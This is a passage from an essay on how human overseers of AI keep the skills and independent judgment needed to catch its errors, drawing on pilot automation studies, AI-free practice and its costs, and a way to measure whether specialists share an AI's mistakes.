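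Research on pilots suggests that hospitals should choose carefully what to practise. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they seldom did so. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew did worse at these tasks. People who oversee AI depend mostly on mental skills of this kind, which had faded in the pilots.

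A ban on AI is also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The problem ended only when Shen and Tamkin switched recruitment platforms and recorded everyone's screen. Supervised tests can at least identify people who have kept their skills, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* suggests that contests without AI already do this for programmers.

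Practice also costs money. If an Anthropic engineer contributes 45 times as much code with AI as without, spending one day a week without it would reduce her weekly total by about a fifth. A company whose rivals skipped the practice would be tempted to skip it too, unless the law required it of everyone. Airlines pay for practice partly because regulators require it.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a much more drastic version, in which a regulator suppresses AI advice until general knowledge recovers and then limits how accurate the advice can be. Kallel and El Louadi call this politically infeasible. It would also mean deliberately giving patients worse advice. Both groups prefer to improve how what people learn is collected and shared, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that this always helps.

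Pilots also have an advantage that many overseers of AI will lack, because they practise the same task the autopilot performs and can do it well enough to land safely. Mathematicians, for example, can keep practising ordinary proofs, but not finding a proof of 17 million lines. As AI moves further beyond human ability, practice will preserve people's existing skills but may not give them the ones they need.

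### Which judgments stay independent of AI

All of these remedies can end up depending on AI. It may write the lessons for new specialists, tell checkers where to look and mark the practice exercises. A doctor who learned about a disease from the same AI that advises her has little basis for noticing when it is wrong about that disease. Even if she is conscientious and works with the AI switched off, she will still make the mistakes she learned from it.

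Using several AI tutors should help. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that collect people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. In this model, replacing several specialised systems with a single global one worsens learning about at least one topic. But different companies' models already share many errors, so several tutors offer less variety than they seem to.

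Some human judgments depend less on AI than others. A chemist who measures a protein, or an official who visits a clinic to look for a freezer, gets evidence that the AI did not supply, unless AI also runs the instrument or writes the inspection report. People can also rely on standards they settled before the AI produced its answer, as mathematicians did with the Riemann hypothesis, provided an AI did not write those standards.

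Judgments about what people want seem the least likely to depend on AI, since nobody needs an AI to tell them whether they would rather save lives in remote villages or in cities. But a minister choosing between vaccine plans also has to know what each plan would do, and the AI may be her only source for that.

Institutions can measure how independent their specialists are of the AI by giving both the same 100 problems with known answers and comparing which ones each gets wrong. Suppose the AI gets ten wrong. A specialist who scores 90 but makes the same ten mistakes would catch none of the AI's errors, while one who scores 70 but gets seven of those ten right could catch most of them. An institution that promoted specialists by score alone would choose the one who is less able to catch the AI's errors.
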